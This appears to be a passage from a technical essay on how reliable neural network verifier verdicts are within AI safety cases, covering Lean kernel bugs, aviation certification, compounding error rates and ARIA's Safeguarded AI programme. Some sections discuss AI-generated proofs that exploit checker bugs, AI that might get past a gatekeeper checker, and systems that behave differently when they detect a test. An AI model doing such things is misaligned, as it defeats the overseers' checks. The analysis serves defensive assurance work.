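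*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a $256 bet between two specialists. Max, a formal methods researcher, predicts that within a year an AI-generated proof will pass comparator and then withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds the flaw. Thomas, who reviews code for Lean's main mathematics library, also expects more soundness bugs but bets that experts will expose any such proof sooner. He points out that exploits tend to be brittle. The Collatz disproof, for instance, fails as soon as someone writes its strange data type as ordinary Lean code, because Lean's front end rejects the type.

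Thomas's argument is convincing for a famous conjecture, because a surprising result attracts experts within hours. But everyone hopes and expects a company's braking controller to be safe, so nobody would have reason to scrutinize a proof that it is.

For now, kernel bugs are a minor concern for verified verifiers. The three ways to prove False that OpenAI reported all need deliberately constructed input, and nobody working on the interval iteration proof or TorchLean had a reason to construct any. Rounding and unproved code are much more likely to make these verifiers' guarantees fail. Lean's developers likewise recommend its strictest checks only for proofs that may be malicious, among which they include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

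A company that has an AI model write its safety proofs falls into that category. It should have a person write the theorem, check the proof with several up-to-date kernels that share as little code as possible, and reject any axiom that comes from a compiled calculation. It should also keep the exported proof so that, if a kernel bug is found and fixed, it can recheck the file with the repaired kernel to see whether the proof depended on the bug.

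## What a verdict can support in an argument for AI safety

An UNSAT verdict, even one with a checked proof, concerns only a network and a formula, while regulators want to know whether an aircraft or a car is safe. A safety case is the written argument that connects the two. It states a claim, such as that a car will not hit the one in front, and sets out the evidence. A verdict can be part of that evidence, but it supports the claim only if every other step of the argument holds.

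### From a verdict to a claim about a car

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides such an argument into three lemmas:

Ξ(f)
for every g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
for every h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))

The first lemma, which is the part a network verifier can prove, is that the network f has a property Ξ. The second is that any network with Ξ gives a controller with property Φ, stated in physical units. The function e converts physical measurements to the network's own scale, and u converts the outputs back. The third lemma is that any controller with Φ makes the whole system s safe (property Ψ).

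In Komendantskaya's example, a car follows another that keeps a constant speed. If the rear car is closing the gap at speed v and brakes at rate B, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before it stops closing. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The cars don't collide if the gap is larger than this and the network brakes at rate B or harder, so the verifier has to prove that the network brakes that hard.

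Suppose the verifier correctly returns UNSAT, but the road is wet and braking slows the car at only 4 metres per second squared. The car now needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 11 metres from the car in front, it hits that car at about 3.5 metres per second. All three lemmas are still true of the mathematical car, but the world model, the description of how the real car and road behave, is wrong.

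| Link | What has to be true | A possible failure | Would checking a certificate reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | avoiding the car in front is what matters | hard braking causes a crash from behind | no |
| World model | the brakes achieve rate B | wet road | no |
| Encoding | the query matches the specification | wrong rescaling of the gap | no |
| Verifier | UNSAT is true of the query | a lost case | yes |
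| Checker | it accepts only valid certificates | a bug in the checker | no |
| Deployed system | the car runs the network that the query describes | conversion to 16-bit numbers | no |

Tool bugs can break the last four links. The encoding depends on parsers and compilers, and the deployed system depends on the software that converts and runs the network. The first two links depend on what people want and what they know about roads. Road tests can expose mistakes in these links, but a verifier assumes that both hold.

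### Evidence for certifying aircraft

Aircraft makers need new kinds of evidence because their usual kind doesn't work for neural networks. For ordinary airborne software, engineers trace the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, and that a single test can exercise every neuron.

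The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace examined whether formal methods could help with learning assurance in their April 2023 report, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Maintenance crews use the estimate on the ground, so a wrong one doesn't directly affect an aircraft in flight. The project applied formal and statistical methods to data quality and to properties such as stability, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate.

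EASA concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of its certification objectives. It recommended no particular tool and named scalability as the main obstacle. In related work on this kind of estimator, researchers checked local properties around the points of a test set instead of properties of the whole input range. Each UNSAT verdict then proves a property only in a small neighbourhood of one test point, and nothing is proved for inputs between the neighbourhoods.

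Describing the allowed inputs is also difficult. Liu explains in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that engineers commonly take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and allow every combination. If the data include air at 30 °C on a runway and a cruising altitude of 11,000 metres, the verifier must also consider air at 30 °C at 11,000 metres, which doesn't exist. A counterexample there has no value for certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, the smallest region without dents that contains every data point. This removes many impossible combinations, but rare weather missing from the data may fall outside the hull, and an UNSAT verdict doesn't cover inputs there.

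Regulators are starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Aviation grades components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through level D, where the effects are minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small level D network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The listed performance evidence consists of test results, so this early case did not depend on a verifier's UNSAT verdict.

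The general rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply its general AI framework to particular areas of aviation. The industry standard for learned components, ED-324, will at first cover only levels C and D. The EUROCAE page for the group writing it, *WG-114*, listed it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

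Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, was more optimistic about small networks. He argued that a network with a few sensor readings as inputs could qualify even at level A if formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing ruled out unintended behaviour. He considered networks that process images too complex for this. He also noted that simple networks, which are the easiest to verify, often have conventional alternatives and mainly save memory or computing time.

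Cofer's slides also show a use for verifiers that requires less trust in them. Collins ran Marabou on a collision avoidance network from Boeing. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. Engineers can confirm such a failure by running the network, so the finding is valuable even if they don't trust Marabou's UNSAT verdicts.

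### Qualifying a verifier

Aviation also has a standard, DO-330, for the tools engineers use. If a company uses a tool to replace or automate a required step and nobody checks its output, the tool needs qualification, which means documented evidence that it does its job. The rules demand less of a verification tool than of a program that generates flight code, because the program can introduce an error, while the verification tool can only fail to detect one. They can demand more of a verification tool if the company uses its results to justify skipping other work.

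A certificate checker could make qualification much easier. If it checks every UNSAT result from the verifier, a company could argue that only the checker needs qualifying. The leading verifiers are large programs that change every year, so requalifying them would be a heavy burden. The argument is weaker if the checker relies on Gurobi for its hardest work, because Gurobi would then need qualifying too.

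Qualifying a tool by testing it can miss bugs that the tests don't trigger. The old average pooling rule in auto_LiRPA, for example, would have passed every test in which the windows did not overlap. *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, a study for NASA by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, also covers theoretical soundness and chains of formal tools. Chains matter here because a verdict about a network can pass through a specification compiler, a parser, a verifier and a checker, and qualifying one of them gives little assurance about the others.

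EASA's guidance also covers part of the last link. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that applicants must show that converting the trained network for the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour. If the hardware or software later changes, applicants must work out which parts of the evidence to redo. These requirements are a sensible response to the rounding problem.

### How errors add up over many verdicts

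A safety case may need many verdicts at once, for instance if engineers divide the input range into 1,000 regions and prove each separately. Suppose 0.03% of UNSAT verdicts are false and the errors are independent. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 is false is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. For 100 verdicts it would be 3%, and for 10,000 it would be 95%.

One bug can make many verdicts wrong, as NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on a single benchmark suggest, so it isn't safe to assume that errors are independent. In the extreme case, the 1,000 verdicts are either all true or all false, and the probability of at least one false verdict is 0.03%. That probability can't exceed 1,000 × 0.03%, or 30%, however the errors are related, so assuming independence does little harm to this claim. It does much more harm in an argument that relies on two tools or two safety systems failing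 independently.

The 0.03% figure is the weaker assumption. It matches α,β-CROWN's record at VNN-COMP 2026 of one penalty in 3,165 definite verdicts, but one error is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could easily be 0.15%, which would raise the result from 26% to 78%. The record also mixes SAT and UNSAT verdicts, and it omits any false UNSAT verdict that no competing tool exposed.

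A tool's average error rate over many networks can also be badly wrong for a particular one. The old pooling bug, for example, mattered only for networks with overlapping windows. An engineer's network either has the feature that triggers a bug or doesn't, so it is more useful to know which layers and settings the developers have tested than to know the average.

### Networks selected by the verifier

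In a competition, the networks are fixed before the tools run, but a development team often changes a network and reruns the verifier until the verdict is UNSAT. The team is then choosing the network partly by the verifier's output, which can greatly increase the chance that the final verdict is false.

Suppose a verifier proves 90% of safe networks and wrongly accepts one unsafe network in 1,000. The table shows what happens to 100,000 candidates.

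| Share of candidates that are safe | Safe networks accepted | Unsafe networks accepted | Share of accepted networks that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 900 | 99 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows, but the results differ because unsafe candidates have more chances to be wrongly accepted when safe ones are rare. If a property is so demanding that no candidate satisfies it, a team that keeps trying will accept only unsafe networks. A benchmark error rate can't be used to detect this problem, because it depends on the benchmark's own mix of true and false properties.

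Training against a faulty verifier can make the problem worse, because it targets only the violations the verifier reports. The faulty verifier from the first section checks only inputs from 0 upwards, so training removes the counterexamples it finds there but does not target violations at negative inputs. Once no violations remain at 0 or above, the verifier returns UNSAT, even though the network may still have violations at negative inputs. How often this happens with real bugs is unknown.

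Using one translation of the specification for both training and verification carries a similar risk. Komendantskaya describes how Vehicle, the tool from the first section that compiles a property into queries for the verifier, can also turn it into a training objective. If the compiler interprets the property incorrectly, training will produce a network that satisfies the wrong version, and the verifier will then check that same version.

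Machine learning teams usually keep test data out of training, and they can do the same with verifiers by training with one and running the final check with another that shares as little code as possible. But if they return to training whenever a network fails the second check, they are selecting for networks that pass that verifier too. A certificate checked in exact arithmetic is better protection, because a missing case leaves a gap in the proof regardless of how the team arrived at the network.

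### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs for far more than supporting the certification of small components. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches that each combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

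Proponents of formal verification argue that testing can't give enough confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss a failure and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They draw a comparison with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better. The comparison is encouraging, although bridge designers also add large safety margins because they know their models are imperfect.

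The paper ranks world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is one that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. Most VNN-COMP queries use no world model, because they concern only a network's inputs and outputs. The equations of motion at ARCH-COMP and the Markov decision processes in probabilistic model checking are small world models written by hand.

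One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but it weakens quickly as n grows. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so even if ε is one in a million, the bound for one hour is only about 96.5%.

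Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because critics can examine a written assumption about braking on wet roads, for example, although the assumption may still be false.

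One proposal for modelling human behaviour is to list what people might do without assigning probabilities. For example, a model of one car following another could let the driver in front brake at any rate up to some maximum, and the proof would have to cover all of those rates. A higher maximum makes the guarantee more reliable but forces the car behind to keep a longer distance. This works when braking is the only behaviour to model, but it is much harder to list everything a person might do after reading advice from a chatbot.

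### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

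The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that specialised ones no longer seemed worth funding. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its current director, Ammann, moves the £18 million reserved for specialised models to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

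ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the mathematics, so none of this refutes the original idea. But the programme's main demonstrations will now be more about ordinary software than learned controllers, so they will provide less evidence about the hardest part of the proposal. Some of its theory projects still deal with neural networks, including Komendantskaya's work on logic for verified machine learning, which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active.

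The revised plan also includes the kind of loop described above, in which AI agents would search for certificates and the system would feed counterexamples from failed attempts into the next round. Ammann's safeguard is to keep the checker small and trusted. Dalrymple argues that an AI system would find such a checker much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. That is probably right, but the kernel bugs of 2026 showed that such a checker can be exploited.

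### Do cheap proofs solve the problem?

Tegmark makes advocates' two main arguments in *Provably Safe AI*. The first is that a proof is easy to check even if it was very hard to find, and he says 300 lines of Python can do the checking. The second is that AI is making proofs easier to produce. In his group's tests, AI proved that existing code met its specification in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI models have since produced far larger proofs, such as the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

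These figures concern ordinary programs. For networks, the support for the first argument weakens as the networks grow:

| Networks | What tools have proved | What checks the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers with 32 and 137 ReLU neurons | conditions on inputs and outputs | a formally verified program |
| ReLU networks with up to 1.7 million parameters | 363 of 400 test properties | a Python program and Gurobi |
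| Vision transformers at VNN-COMP | the class stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | nothing |
| Large language models | no broad safety property | nothing |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the largest network in the second row. Cheap AI labour helps less with this gap than with verifying ordinary software. Most of the work of verifying a program used to require experts, whom AI can replace, but large networks are hard to verify because there are so many cases to check and the bounds are loose. AI could still help by inventing better bounds or designing networks that are easier to verify.

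Tegmark's own proposal avoids the problem by not deploying the network. An AI would turn what it has learned into ordinary code, with a proof, and people would run that code. The best evidence for this route comes from HACMS, a US military research programme. Ammann notes that its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But some of what a network learns may not fit into readable code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not their own method of recognising their mother. Engineers need networks most for perception, which is also where ordinary code is least likely to replace them.

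Critics argue that specifications and world models are more likely to fail than the proofs, and that the properties people can prove are narrow. The table supports the second point. A proof that a road sign classifier gives the same answer when each pixel changes by 1/255 doesn't cover a sign with snow on it. For a chatbot, nobody has a formula for "harmful advice", and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that writing one would require a very detailed world model.

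The two sides are closer on the first point than they appear. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme funds work to help people examine both. They disagree about whether people can write and audit good enough specifications for open-ended systems. People can often do this for an aircraft component with five inputs, but nobody has shown how to do it for a general-purpose assistant.

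Tool bugs still deserve attention despite the critics' point. For small controllers, where the specification is short and the physics well understood, the verifier may well be the least reliable part of the safety argument. It is also the easiest part for engineers to fix, by checking certificates.

### Combining a proof with tests

When a verifier wrongly returns UNSAT, it has missed inputs that violate the property, but the system may seldom receive those inputs. A proof that is only probably correct can therefore be useful alongside tests. Aviation commonly limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

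Suppose instead that there is a 0.03% chance that the proof is wrong and that every other link holds. The network then meets the limit if, when its proof is wrong, it fails at most once in about 300,000 hours, because 0.0003 × 1/300,000 is one in a billion. About 900,000 hours of testing without a failure would support that rate with 95% confidence, which is feasible in simulation if the simulator is accurate. The calculation is rough because it treats that 95% confidence as certainty, but it shows how a fallible proof could replace most of an impossible amount of testing.

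The number of test hours saved depends directly on the chance that the proof is wrong. If selection had raised that chance to 9.9%, as in the second row of the earlier table, the same argument would need about 300 million hours of tests.
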